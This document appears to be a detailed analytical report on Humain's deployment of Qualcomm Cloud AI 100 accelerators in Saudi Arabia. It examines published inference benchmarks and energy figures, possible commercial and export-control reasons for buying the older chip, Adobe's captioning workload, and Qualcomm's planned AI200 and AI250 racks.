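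| Weights | Size (GB) | Requests needed for 4,528 tokens/s on four chips | Requests needed for 5,793 tokens/s on six chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 bits | 35 | 289 | 247 |
| MXFP6 | 54.7 | 452 | 385 |
| 8 bits | 70 | 578 | 493 |
| 16 bits | 140 | does not fit | 987 |

Only one entry is below 256, and it assumes 4-bit weights, which Qualcomm's software would expand to 6 bits. The calculation also leaves out the extra time needed to read the key-value caches. If the speeds are medians over all four load levels, as the description of the method suggests, the typical number of open requests was well below 256.

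A larger batch would not have helped if the card was doing 16-bit arithmetic, as it does when the weights are in MXFP6. Each token of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion operations, so an Ultra card at its 16-bit peak of 288 TFLOPS can generate at most 2,057 tokens per second, less than half the listed speed. Speculative decoding can get around the memory limit, but it adds arithmetic, so it can't explain the listed speed either.

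The speeds also hardly fall as the models grow. On one card, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, runs at 7,347 tokens per second, and Llama 3.3 70B is only 38% slower despite being 64 times as large. Granite-20B is even faster than GPT-2. The GPU results are odd in the same way. The H200 generated 3,642 tokens per second with GPT-2 and 5,366 with Llama 3.3 70B, which is about 600 times as large. The server's processor or the test program probably limited the small models, while the speeds reported for the largest models are higher than the hardware allows.

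Mistakenly dividing the tokens from all requests by the time a single request took could inflate the speeds. If 500 requests ran in several groups, this would count the tokens of every group but the time of only one. The researchers define inference time as the time for one request, which fits this explanation, but it is still a guess.

### The October version

The October version of *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters* tests 12 models with four requests at a time and compares the Ultra only with A100s. The new speeds are far lower. To compare eight Ultra cards with eight A100s, the paper scales up results from smaller setups, assuming that twice as many copies of a model would produce text twice as fast.

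| Model | Tokens/s, 8 A100s | Watts | Tokens/s, 8 Ultra cards | Watts | Ultra's tokens per joule relative to A100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 5,226 | 2,410 | 6,976 | 1,216 | 2.65 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 636 | 2,493 | 821 | 1,156 | 2.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (AWQ) | 1,357 | 2,481 | 77 | 1,052 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 272 | 2,621 | 77 | 1,143 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (AWQ) | 170 | 2,210 | 36 | 1,103 | 0.42 |
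| Nemotron-70B | 104 | 2,983 | 48 | 1,191 | 1.16 |

Qualcomm's cards were now more efficient for only three of the 12 models: GPT-2, Granite and Nemotron. Llama 3.3 70B's speed fell from 4,528 tokens per second on one card to 4.5, a factor of about a thousand. The drop from 256 requests to four could explain a factor of 64 at most. The October model was also an AWQ version with 4-bit weights, but this should have made it faster, if anything.

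The October speeds are physically possible but look too low for the hardware. With four requests and weights in MXFP6, an Ultra card could in theory generate about 40 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model, but Nemotron reached only six. The two 8-billion-parameter models in the table are nearly the same size, yet Granite ran more than ten times as fast as Llama on the Ultra cards, while Llama was faster on the A100s. This suggests that the software or its settings caused the difference. The October figures therefore show what one team, with Qualcomm's help, got from the cards under a light load, and a better setup could probably do more.

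The researchers stress that Qualcomm's cards draw 10 to 35 times less power. The highest figure comes from comparing one AI100 chip running Granite at 36 watts with four A100s at 1,246 watts. But the four A100s generated about 12 times as many tokens per second, so the AI100 used 2.8 times less energy per token.

The Next Platform's *How Qualcomm Can Compete With Nvidia For Datacenter AI Inference* (2025) misstates the October results. It describes the A100s as more efficient on GPT-2, Granite and Nemotron and Qualcomm's cards as more efficient on the other models, but the researchers found the reverse. It also estimates that matching four or eight A100s would take one to four racks of Qualcomm cards, with 16 cards per server. In the researchers' own table, the worst case is Llama 3.1 8B, for which eight A100s equal about 141 Ultra cards, which would need nine servers, or slightly more than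 one rack.

### Qualcomm's own figures from 2024

In April 2024, Qualcomm (2024) published language-model speeds for a server with 16 Ultra cards, using MXFP6 weights and 16-bit arithmetic. The speeds below are for the whole server, and Qualcomm gives each as a minimum.

| Model | Prompt and answer length (tokens each) | Tokens/s, batch of 1 | Tokens/s, batch of 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 7B | 128 | 1,500 | 46,000 |
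| Llama 7B | 2,048 | 1,350 | 7,300 |
| Llama 70B | 128 | 110 | 5,700 |
| Llama 70B | 2,048 | 100 | 3,500 |

Batch size explains most of the gap between Qualcomm's 1,500 tokens per second from 16 cards and the San Diego result of 5,531 from half a card with a model of similar size. Qualcomm's figure is for a batch of one and works out to 94 tokens per second per card, close to the ceiling of about 100 for a 7-billion-parameter model. At a batch of 64, the rate rises to 2,875 per card. The rest of the gap could come from handling up to 256 requests and using a newer version of the software.

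They cannot explain the gap with the larger model. Qualcomm reported 5,700 tokens per second for Llama 70B, or 356 per card, and the July figure is nearly 13 times as high. Qualcomm said further optimization could raise its results to as much as four times their current level, but that would still be only about 1,425 per card. A chipmaker is unlikely to have understated its own product's speed by so much.

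The figures in Qualcomm's sheet agree better with the arithmetic. With a batch of 64, memory limits the 70-billion-parameter model to about 640 tokens per second per card, and Qualcomm claims 56% of that. However, the figures come from the manufacturer and are for older Llama models. The sheet also omits the time per token for the batch of 64. If each card ran its own copy of the model, each user would get about 5.6 tokens per second. If four cards shared a copy, each user would get about 22, but the server could handle only a quarter as many users at once.

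Humain's 1,024 accelerators, if they are Ultra cards, would fill 64 such servers. At Qualcomm's rates, the servers would together generate about 365,000 tokens per second with Llama 70B and short texts, or 224,000 with long ones. These figures are better for planning the deployment than any from the July study, though Humain's models and software will differ.

### Results in the MLPerf benchmark

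The AI100 has a longer record in MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons. The group sets the models and the required accuracy, and companies submit their own results. MLCommons added power measurements in 2021, and Qualcomm (2021) then advertised the AI100 as the most efficient chip for inference.

Unlike the San Diego figures, these power measurements cover the whole system. In results that Qualcomm (2022) published from version 1.1, a server with eight Pro cards running the language model BERT answered 4,903 queries per second at 765 watts, with answers at least 99% as accurate as the original model's. When the target was 99.9%, the same type of server used 16-bit arithmetic and answered 2,250 queries per second at 764 watts, less than half as many per watt.

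The server's design also affects efficiency. For the object-detection model RetinaNet, Qualcomm (2022) reported 2.0 queries per second per watt from a server with eight Pro cards and 1.7 from a different server with 18. *Inside the Qualcomm Cloud AI 100-Series Inference Accelerators* (McDowell, 2024) reports that by September 2023, a server with 16 Pro cards was 15% to 20% more efficient in language processing and computer vision than in Qualcomm's earlier entries.

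The Ultra first appeared in MLPerf Inference 4.0, in March 2024, as a preview, the category for hardware not yet available. In a statement in AIwire's *MLPerf Inference 4.0 Results Showcase GenAI; Nvidia Still Dominates* (2024), Qualcomm claimed that the Ultra delivered 2.5 to 3 times the Pro's performance at under 150 watts per card. Because the Ultra's rated power is twice the Pro's, it would be 25% to 50% more efficient. MLCommons had just added Llama 2 70B to the tests, but Qualcomm's statement covers only language processing, computer vision and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA MLPerf Inference v4.0 is Out* noted "a handful of Qualcomm results" and said MLPerf appeared to be the company's main marketing tool.

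Engineers later tripled image generation speed without changing the hardware. On the type of server used for the official entry, two Ultra cards went from 0.356 to 1.077 Stable Diffusion XL images per second, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Learn to Optimize Stable Diffusion on Qualcomm Cloud AI 100*. The engineers spread the work over more chips and reused parts of the picture that change little between steps, and the images still met MLPerf's accuracy rules. At the cards' full rated power, the energy per image fell from about 840 joules to 280. Older image results may understate what the card can do.

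These results are mostly of historical interest to a buyer who wants to run a chatbot, because they cover the kinds of work that suit the AI100 best. The benchmark has also changed since then. Version 6.0, from April 2026, includes multimodal and video models, and even the results from Nvidia, AMD and Intel are only partly comparable, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026).

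### Energy per token

In *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg's computing center ran Llama 3 8B on Nvidia's H100 and H200 and AMD's MI300X at different power limits. The model is similar in size to those in the San Diego and Qualcomm tests. The H100 was most efficient at 300 watts, where it generated 1,473 tokens per second. At 700 watts it generated 2,191, or 49% more with more than twice the power.

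The table converts the results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to joules per token, so lower is better. The conversion assumes that every card in Qualcomm's sheet draws its full 150 watts and that every GPU in the Erlangen test draws as much power as its limit allows.

| Test | Hardware | Batch or open requests | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---:|
| San Diego, July 2025, Llama 3.1 8B | 2 AI100 chips | 32 to 256 | 0.03 |
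| Qualcomm, 2024, Llama 7B, short texts | 16 Ultra cards | 64 | 0.05 |
| Qualcomm, 2024, Llama 7B, long texts | 16 Ultra cards | 64 | 0.33 |
| Qualcomm, 2024, Llama 7B, short texts | 16 Ultra cards | 1 | 1.6 |
| San Diego, October 2025, Granite 3.2 8B | 8 Ultra cards | 4 | 1.4 |
| San Diego, October 2025, Llama 3.1 8B (AWQ) | 8 Ultra cards | 4 | 13.7 |
| San Diego, October 2025, Llama 3.1 8B (AWQ) | 8 A100s | 4 | 1.8 |
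| Erlangen, 2026, Llama 3 8B | H100 at 300 W | largest stable batch | 0.20 |
| Erlangen, 2026, Llama 3 8B | H100 at 700 W | largest stable batch | 0.32 |
| Erlangen, 2026, Llama 3 8B | MI300X at 750 W | largest stable batch | 0.41 |

The AI100 results differ from each other by a factor of about 500, far more than any plausible difference between the AI100 and a GPU. Qualcomm's own figures at a batch of 64 are above or below the H100's, depending on the length of the texts. The H100 could probably do better too. If its weights were stored at 16 bits, its memory bandwidth would allow 150 passes through the model per second, so a batch of only ten would be enough to reach 1,473 tokens per second.

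None of these tests includes Nvidia's current GPUs, so any comparison with them has to rely on specifications. Ultra cards need about 50% more power than a GB300 rack to provide the same memory bandwidth. The Nvidia GPUs should therefore use about a third less energy per token when memory bandwidth limits speed and both systems store the weights in the same number of bits.

Qualcomm now advertises that later products with a memory technology it calls HBC produce up to eight times as many tokens per watt as GPU systems. This figure is the company's own estimate and does not apply to the AI100.

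### What a buyer should measure

A buyer can settle most of these questions by testing one Ultra server and one GPU server for a few weeks. *AI Application Benchmarking* advises computing centers to choose hardware by its speed and efficiency on their own work and by the state of its software, rather than by peak specifications. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares five other AI accelerators with GPUs. In that comparison, the best hardware changed with batch size, text length and model size, so a single published speed is a poor guide even when it is correct.

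1. **Use the model and requests planned for the service.** For Humain, this could mean ALLaM with real Arabic questions, or a captioning model with typical images for Adobe. The buyer should prepare the model in the number format intended for daily use and check the quality of its answers. The San Diego researchers warn that compiling can take hours, so the schedule needs room for several attempts. The GPU server deserves the same amount of tuning.
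2. **Fix the response time before measuring speed.** The buyer might require that 95% of users see the first word within two seconds and then get at least ten tokens per second. The tester adds users until the server misses one of these targets. The total speed just before that point is the one to compare.
3. **Measure power at the wall.** A meter on the server's supply includes the processor and fans, which the San Diego readings left out. It should run at full load, at normal load and with no users, because a service is rarely busy all day. Golden and colleagues found that three of the accelerator types they tested drew 10% to 60% more power when idle than Nvidia and AMD GPUs. They did not test Qualcomm's.
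4. **Calculate the cost per token.** The buyer adds the cost of the hardware, electricity, cooling and staff over the server's working life and divides the total by the number of tokens it will actually write.

A rough example with invented prices shows how much hardware and electricity each add to the cost of generating tokens. Suppose a server with eight Ultra cards costs $100,000, lasts four years and is busy half the time. At Qualcomm's rate for Llama 70B with short texts, it generates 2,850 tokens per second when busy, or about 180 billion over its life, so the hardware costs 56 cents per million tokens. If the server draws 1.8 kilowatts day and night and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds less than 4 cents. Halving the power use would save under 2 cents per million tokens, while keeping the server busy all the time would save 28 cents in hardware costs alone.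 At this power draw and electricity price, electricity would cost more than the hardware only if the server cost less than about $6,300.

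## Weighing the reasons for buying an older chip

Humain has never explained in detail why it took AI100s when its October 2025 plan named only the AI200 and AI250. Part of the explanation is that the AI200 was not due until late 2026, so Qualcomm had no newer racks to deliver in February. But Humain could have waited, or bought a little more from Nvidia or AMD. There are five plausible reasons for buying AI100s anyway, and several may be true at once. Ordered from most to least evidence, they are practice for the AI200, the two companies' commercial interests, the chip's suitability for certain work, a shortage of newer chips, and US export controls.

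### Practice for the AI200

The two companies were preparing for a large installation before the racks arrived. Qualcomm announced an AI engineering center on Humain's premises in Riyadh to support the planned 200 megawatts of Qualcomm hardware. It was to open in December 2025, two months before the delivery. Its engineers would get AI models running on the hardware, help Humain expand its products, and speed up the services that connect PCs with the data center. Qualcomm also promised "world-class AI training capabilities" there, which probably means courses for people, since its accelerators are built for inference.

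The announcement's wording could include the older AI100, whose full name is Cloud AI 100. It described the hardware as Qualcomm's "Cloud AI" products, "including" the AI200 and AI250. Qualcomm had working AI200 cards by 28 February 2026, when it published a video of one running a model with 350 billion parameters. Whole racks were due later that year.

The management software is better evidence, because Qualcomm described Humain as already deploying it in March. It manages whole racks, and a handful of cards would give Humain's staff little practice at dealing with faults. If each card failed once in five years, a rate invented for illustration, an operator with eight cards would see a failure every seven or eight months, and one with 1,024 cards would see about four a week. This could explain why Humain wanted more than a few test servers.

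Much of the work on models would carry over to the AI200 too, since the two chips share a compiler. Qualcomm also offers the same AI Inference Suite for the AI200 and the Ultra card. The suite lets an operator run models directly on a server, on a virtual machine, or as a service for customers. A team that had run ALLaM on AI100s would know most of the steps for the AI200.

Experience with power and cooling would carry over much less. The AI200 rack draws 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. In a rack of ten servers with eight Ultra cards each, the cards would need about 12 kilowatts. All 1,024 Ultra cards together have a rated power only slightly above that of one AI200 rack, so installing them would teach Humain's technicians little about running a hall full of AI200 racks.

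Practice is also unlikely to be the only reason. Engineers can compile a model without an AI100, as *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters* notes, so they need the cards mainly to test and run it. Amin also named a paying customer, Adobe, and did not call the installation a trial. An internal plan that described the AI100 racks as a pilot would confirm that practice was a reason. The explanation would also gain support if the same staff and management software took over the AI200 racks when they arrived.

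It is unclear whether the engineering center opened on schedule. In November 2026, Mohammed Yaqoub, Qualcomm's general manager for Saudi Arabia, told the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) that the company had formally opened its Riyadh office to work directly with customers and partners. That office may be separate from the engineering center.

### What each company stood to gain

Qualcomm needed a customer it could show to others, because its AI200 would have to compete with Nvidia and AMD hardware that many data centers already used, and buyers would want to know who else had taken the risk. With AI100 racks at Humain, Qualcomm could present Amin to its investors as a data-center customer in June 2026, about half a year before the AI200 was due. Amon later told Asharq Al-Awsat that Humain was the first customer for the company's data-center plans, which shows how much Qualcomm valued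 the connection.

Qualcomm could have offered a steep discount to win such a customer without much effect on its results. At the assumed $10,000 per card, the whole order would come to 0.2% of the company's data-center target for fiscal 2027.

The same discount could have made an old chip economical for Humain. In October Qualcomm promised that the AI200 and AI250 would offer "industry-leading performance per total cost of ownership", meaning more work for the combined cost of buying and running the equipment. But in the earlier example of a server with eight Ultra cards, hardware accounted for 56 of the roughly 60 cents that a million tokens cost. Halving the hardware price would cut the total to about 32 cents, saving more than any improvement in power efficiency could.

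Humain may also have wanted to avoid depending on one supplier. A company that can run its models on Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm hardware is better placed to negotiate prices. But the AI100 order is too small to worry Nvidia, since 1,024 Ultra cards have about the memory bandwidth of one Nvidia rack. The order would instead help Humain by keeping its partnership with Qualcomm going until larger orders were possible.

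No price or investment terms are public. Ferreira and the other journalists who covered the delivery gave no price, and Qualcomm's announcement of the engineering center includes no budget, purchase commitment or stake in Humain. The commercial explanation therefore rests on motives the companies plainly had rather than on a known deal. The contract would show whether that explanation is right. If Humain lists its shares, as Amin intends, its prospectus might disclose any large commitments to Qualcomm, though a purchase of this size could be too small to appear.

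### Work that suits the chip

Humain may have bought the cards for jobs that suit them, such as the captioning later announced for Adobe, and used its AMD and Nvidia GPUs to generate long answers. No published test compares the three chips on Adobe's work, so the advantage is theoretical.

Humain and Qualcomm have given more attention to how the data center works with Humain's PCs. Middle East AI News reported that the companies called the combination the world's first fully optimized edge-to-cloud hybrid AI system. Humain has offered its newest PC, the Horizon Ultra, to businesses since 20 September 2026. It has a Snapdragon X2 Elite processor and, according to Qualcomm (2026), follows this hybrid design. An employee could have the PC summarize a confidential contract without sending it anywhere, and pass a harder question to a larger model in the data center. The first version runs Windows,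 and Humain plans to add its own operating system in 2027.

This design gives Humain a reason to work with Qualcomm but hardly a reason to buy AI100s. A PC can send a request over the network to any accelerator, and Qualcomm does not mention the AI100 in its announcement of the Horizon Ultra. The PC and the AI100 both contain Hexagon cores, but developers must still compile a model separately for each. The requests that a PC passes on are also likely to need large models, and the AI100 is weakest at running large models that write long answers.

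A fast GPU in Germany could finish answering a user in Riyadh long before a local Ultra card. Middle East AI News presented low latency, or short delays, as a benefit of the hybrid design. A signal takes at least about 43 milliseconds to travel from Riyadh to Frankfurt and back in optical fiber, and a local data center saves most of that. But an Ultra card running the 34-billion-parameter ALLaM at 8 bits takes at least 62 milliseconds for every token. A 100-token answer would take at least 6.2 seconds on the Ultra, against about 0.4 seconds at best on one of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs.

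To confirm the explanation, Humain would have to publish which models and requests it sends to the AI100s, or a test it ran before buying. A record of PCs passing short tasks such as image recognition to the AI100s would support both kinds of fit.

### A shortage of newer chips

Ferreira suggested that Humain bought what it could get, because the latest chips were on back order for months or even years. The timing somewhat supports this, since reports of AMD and Nvidia GPUs in service at Humain, such as TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), date from about six months after the Qualcomm delivery. The AI100s may therefore have been among the first accelerators Humain could install in large numbers.

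The small size of the order counts against a GPU shortage as the reason for buying AI100s. Humain was negotiating for many thousands of GPUs, and a shortage would have to be extreme to keep it from getting the 70 or so AMD GPUs needed to match the Ultra cards' total bandwidth. The AI100s also don't seem to have given Humain much of a head start with customers. On the day AMD announced that its GPUs were serving customers, Qualcomm and Humain were still describing Adobe's move as a future event.

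A shortage could still have played a part if Humain ordered the AI100s in late 2025 and its other suppliers could not promise a delivery date. The order date and the delivery times that Nvidia and AMD quoted would show whether it did. For now, Ferreira's suggestion is a guess, which the article qualifies with "perhaps".

### The export rule for Saudi Arabia

US export controls could have been a reason to buy the AI100 if it was easier to get permission for it than for a newer chip. The controls cover powerful AI chips that depend on US technology, even when a foreign factory makes them, as TSMC does for Qualcomm. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, sorts countries into groups with different requirements and places Saudi Arabia in group D:4. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists Saudi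 Arabia among the countries to which exporting advanced chips requires a license.

The law was unclear when the racks arrived. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the license requirement worldwide. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it had not issued a replacement by June 2026, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt's *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new regulation restores the earlier license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

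An exporter therefore needs a license or a license exception to send a sufficiently powerful chip to Saudi Arabia today. The government evidently expected the same in February, since it had given Humain special permission to buy advanced chips three months earlier. In July 2026 BIS eased the terms for the neighboring United Arab Emirates, but not for Saudi Arabia. It took the UAE out of group D:4 and created a separate approval system for individual companies there, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes.

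### The AI100's total processing performance

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak TOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each value. If a chip has different peaks for different number formats, BIS uses the highest TPP, and it excludes operations that the chip skips because of sparsity. For many chips, BIS also considers performance density, which is the TPP divided by the silicon's area in square millimeters. This keeps designers from avoiding the limit by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones.

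The thresholds appear in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and Morrison Foerster lists no change to them in the November 2026 rule. For data-center chips they create two classes:

- **3A090.a**, the stricter class, covers a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92.
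- **3A090.b** covers chips with a density below 5.92 if they have a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The next table applies the formula to Qualcomm's cards. Where Qualcomm publishes two peaks, the table gives both. The last row is a lesser-known card with four chips of eight cores each, which appears in Qualcomm's developer documentation.

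| Card | Peak TOPS per chip at 8 bits | TPP per chip | TPP of all chips on the card |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI100 Standard | 325 or 350 | 2,600 or 2,800 | 2,600 or 2,800 |
| AI100 Pro | 375 or 400 | 3,000 or 3,200 | 3,000 or 3,200 |
| AI100 Ultra | 217.5 | 1,740 | 6,960 |
| AI 080 Ultra | 154.5 | 1,236 | 4,944 |

BIS applies the thresholds to each integrated circuit and classifies a larger product by the circuits it contains. The four chips on an Ultra card are separate circuits, so the relevant figure is the TPP of one chip. The card's total of 6,960 is above 4,800, but that alone does not put it in the stricter class.

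Even that figure is open to dispute, because BIS assumes the highest speed the manufacturer claims for the circuit. If the Ultra uses the same chip as the Pro at a slower clock speed, BIS could rate each of its chips at the Pro's 400 TOPS, for a TPP of 3,200 instead of 1,740.

### The missing die area

Calculating the performance density requires the chip's area. TechInsights' *Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Digital Floorplan Analysis* identifies the manufacturing process as TSMC's N7 FinFET. FinFET transistors are non-planar, so BIS counts the silicon area, but the public summary of the analysis does not give the size. It is still possible to work out which sizes would put the chip in each class.

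| TPP per chip | 3A090.a | 3A090.b | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,740 (Ultra at its own speed) | up to 294 mm² | 294 to 544 mm² | above 544 mm² |
| 2,600 (Standard, lower figure) | up to 439 mm² | 439 to 1,625 mm² | above 1,625 mm² |
| 3,200 (Pro, higher figure) | up to 541 mm² | 541 to 2,000 mm² | above 2,000 mm² |

Chipmakers can't normally print a single chip larger than about 860 square millimeters, so the Standard and Pro must fall into one of the two classes. The Ultra could fall outside both, but only if BIS uses the lower TPP and the chip is larger than 544 square millimeters.

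The stricter class seems most likely. Nvidia's A100, made with the same generation of TSMC technology, measures 826 square millimeters and has a TDP at least three times that of a Pro card. An AI100 of 541 square millimeters would be about two thirds as large, which would be surprising for a chip that runs on a 75-watt card. An area between 294 and 541 square millimeters seems more plausible, and in that range the Ultra's class would depend on which TPP BIS uses.

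The chip's class determines whether Qualcomm needed a license. An exception called Advanced Computing Authorized lets exporters ship data-center chips in 3A090.b to countries in group D:4 without a license or advance notice to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Data-center chips in 3A090.a do not qualify. Qualcomm therefore probably needed a license to send AI100s to Humain, but this is uncertain without the die area or the official classification.

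### The permission Humain received

The only public authorization for Humain dates from 19 November 2025, when the US Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that Humain and the Emirati company G42 could each buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the government was still discussing with them. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) also describes the limit as an amount of computing power.

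The word "equivalent" suggests that the permission could include chips from other makers, but the statement does not mention Qualcomm, and no license for AI100s is public. If the government measures equivalence by TPP, Humain's cards would use less than 1% of the allowance. A GB300 GPU has a TPP of 60,000 (its peak of 15,000 TFLOPS at 4 bits, multiplied by 4). The 1,024 Ultra cards have a combined TPP of 7.1 million, equal to about 119 GB300s, or 0.3% of the limit. Counting every chip at 400 TOPS would raise this to 218 GB300s, or 0.6%.

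The authorization is the main reason to doubt that export controls drove the purchase. Three months before the racks arrived, the US had agreed in principle to let Humain buy chips with a TPP more than 18 times that of even a Pro card. If Humain had wanted to avoid licenses, the AI 080 Ultra would have been a safer choice. Its chips have a TPP of 1,236, below every threshold, and the card has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as the AI100 Ultra. But BIS might count these chips at a higher speed too, if they are AI100s with half their cores switched off.

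Export controls could have mattered more if Humain ordered the AI100s before November 2025, when it had no public authorization, or if it was slow to meet the security requirements. An AI100 in the less strict class could then have shipped while the GB300s waited. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* reports that Qualcomm plans accelerators for China that stay below the export-control thresholds. Those are future products for a different market, and they aren't evidence about the AI100, which Qualcomm announced three years before the US introduced these controls in October 2022.

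Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter also needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The 1,024 Ultra cards total 7.1 million TPP, which is below the limit, but they would total 13.1 million if BIS counts every chip at 400 TOPS. Linked data centers count together, so Humain's Nvidia and AMD GPUs could put Humain far over the limit if they also served such companies. Adobe is American, so its work does not count toward the total.

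Someone who has one of the cards may be able to check its classification easily, because Qualcomm's *Export Compliance* page lets visitors look up a product's export class by part number. If the class is 3A090.a, the Bureau of Industry and Security should have a license application with a purchase order and the total TPP of the shipment. Those documents would also show whether Humain bought 1,024 chips, cards or servers, but the US government does not normally publish them.

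## What has followed: Adobe's workload and the 200-megawatt plan

Humain had linked the AI100 racks to a customer, Adobe, and to a much larger plan for 200 megawatts of Qualcomm hardware. By early December 2026, Qualcomm was saying that Adobe had moved some of its work to Humain, but nobody had published how much. The 200 megawatts remained a target, and neither Humain nor Qualcomm had announced that any AI200 racks had arrived.

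### From generating images to captioning them

In November 2025, Adobe planned to use Humain's data centers for Firefly Foundry, a service that builds image generators trained on a company's own content (Adobe, 2025). Qualcomm was to supply AI200 and AI250 racks to run diffusion models that generate images and video at large scale.

By 31 August 2026 the work had become what Qualcomm called "regional AI data captioning". Captions, such as "two men drinking coffee outside a mud-brick house", make pictures searchable. Developers also need them to train image generators, which learn from pictures paired with text. The companies have not explained what Adobe's captions are for. But the November plan included image generators built on datasets from the Arab world, so the captions may well be training material, in which case captioning would be preparation for the original plan rather than a replacement.

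A captioning model processes an image once and then writes a few dozen tokens, while an image generator needs many passes over the whole picture. Generating a video takes far more work than generating a single picture. Someone who asks for a picture usually waits for it, but a captioning job can run overnight in large batches, so the AI100's slow responses with large models matter much less for captioning.

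A few servers might be enough for Adobe. In the earlier example, a 34-billion-parameter model reads 2,000 tokens and writes a 100-token caption, in batches of 32. With weights in MXFP6, an Ultra card takes at least 0.62 seconds per caption, 0.47 to read and 0.15 to write. One server with eight cards could therefore caption up to 1.1 million images a day. The full installation of 1,024 cards could caption up to about 140 million, or 14 million at a tenth of that speed. Adobe has not published the size of its collection, so the job could use all the cards or leave most of them idle.

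Image generation could use much more of the hardware. Middle East AI News (2026) reported that Adobe would give more than 27 million Saudi citizens and residents free access to its image tools and a new Arabic-language image generator by the end of 2026. The article describes the offer as separate from the captioning project and does not link it to Qualcomm's hardware. The best published result for Stable Diffusion XL works out to about 1.9 seconds per image on one Ultra card. If each of the 27 million people made one picture a day with a similar model, they would keep about 580 Ultra cards busy around the clock.

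### Which chip does the captioning

Taken literally, the name "Dragonfly" in Qualcomm's August announcement rules out the AI100. Qualcomm's accelerator overview, *Inference‑first architecture built for hyperscale*, uses that name for the AI200, AI250 and AI300, but calls the older card the "Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra". The AI250 was not due until mid-2027 and the AI300 not until 2028, so on that reading only the AI200 is left.

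However, Qualcomm uses the brand loosely. On the same page, it describes its Cloud AI software kit as a tool for "Dragonfly AI accelerators", although the kit began as the software for the AI100. The August announcement may simply use the new name for all of Qualcomm's data-center chips. Al-Eqtisadiah also confused the brand names in its November interview with Mohammed Yaqoub, Qualcomm's general manager for Saudi Arabia. It wrote "Dragonfly" in Arabic, followed in brackets by "Dragonwing", the name of Qualcomm's industrial chips.

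Neither Adobe nor Humain has named the card, but the AI100 is more likely because it is the only Qualcomm accelerator that Humain has publicly reported receiving. Middle East AI News also expected the AI200 and AI250 only in later phases, but it had written much the same in February and may not have checked again. A small early batch of AI200s is possible, since Qualcomm had working cards by February and one customer's captioning might need only a few.

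### Whether Adobe's work is running

In its August announcement, Qualcomm described Adobe's move as still to come. Middle East AI News reported that the captioning workloads "are now running". It attributes this to the three companies but gives no start date or volume, so it could have misread the announcement.

Better evidence came on 17 November, when Yaqoub told Al-Eqtisadiah that Adobe had recently become the first international software company to move AI workloads to Humain's platform. Yaqoub is a manager at Qualcomm, the supplier, and may have been repeating the August headline. But this description of the move as complete came eleven weeks after that headline, so at least some captioning had fairly likely begun. There are no public figures for the number of images, the number of accelerators in use or what Adobe pays. The companies expected others to follow Adobe but did not name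 any.

### The wording of the 200-megawatt target

In October 2025 Qualcomm wrote that Humain was "targeting 200 megawatts" of AI200 and AI250 racks, "starting in 2026". By September 2026 Middle East AI News was reporting the target as 200 megawatts "by the end of the year", a deadline that was not in the October plan.

In November, Yaqoub still described capacity "reaching 200 megawatts" as a target and gave no date for it. The interview does not include a figure for what Humain had installed.

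If AI100 racks count toward the 200-megawatt target, installation began in February with about a thousandth of that amount. But the October wording implies that only AI200 and AI250 racks count, and as of 5 December 2026 there was no public evidence that their installation had begun.

### The AI200 and the AI250

The racks in the October plan are much more powerful than the AI100 hardware. According to Qualcomm's *AI200*, a rack holds 56 cards with 768 GB of LPDDR memory each, or 43 terabytes in total. Qualcomm's overview page lists 38.6 terabytes for the same rack, with no explanation for the difference. The rack reads 414 terabytes per second from memory, or 7.4 per card, more than 13 times the rate of an Ultra card.

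One AI200 rack therefore has about three quarters of the memory bandwidth of all 1,024 Ultra cards, and a third of their memory. The gain in efficiency is smaller. The AI200 rack reads about 3.0 terabytes per second per kilowatt of rated power, compared with about 2.4 for the Ultra cards after the earlier allowance for servers and cooling. Nvidia's GB300 rack reads 576 terabytes per second at roughly the same power as the AI200 rack, so the AI200's advantage over it is memory capacity, which is more than twice as large.

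Qualcomm designed the AI250 to get around the bandwidth limit. In most accelerators, every weight must travel from the memory to the processor, even if the processor uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. Qualcomm's *AI250* introduces High Bandwidth Compute (HBC), which places computing circuits directly under a stack of memory chips. When the model writes a token, these circuits can multiply the weights there and send only the much smaller results to the main processor. Work that uses each weight many times, such as reading a long prompt, can still go to the main processor.

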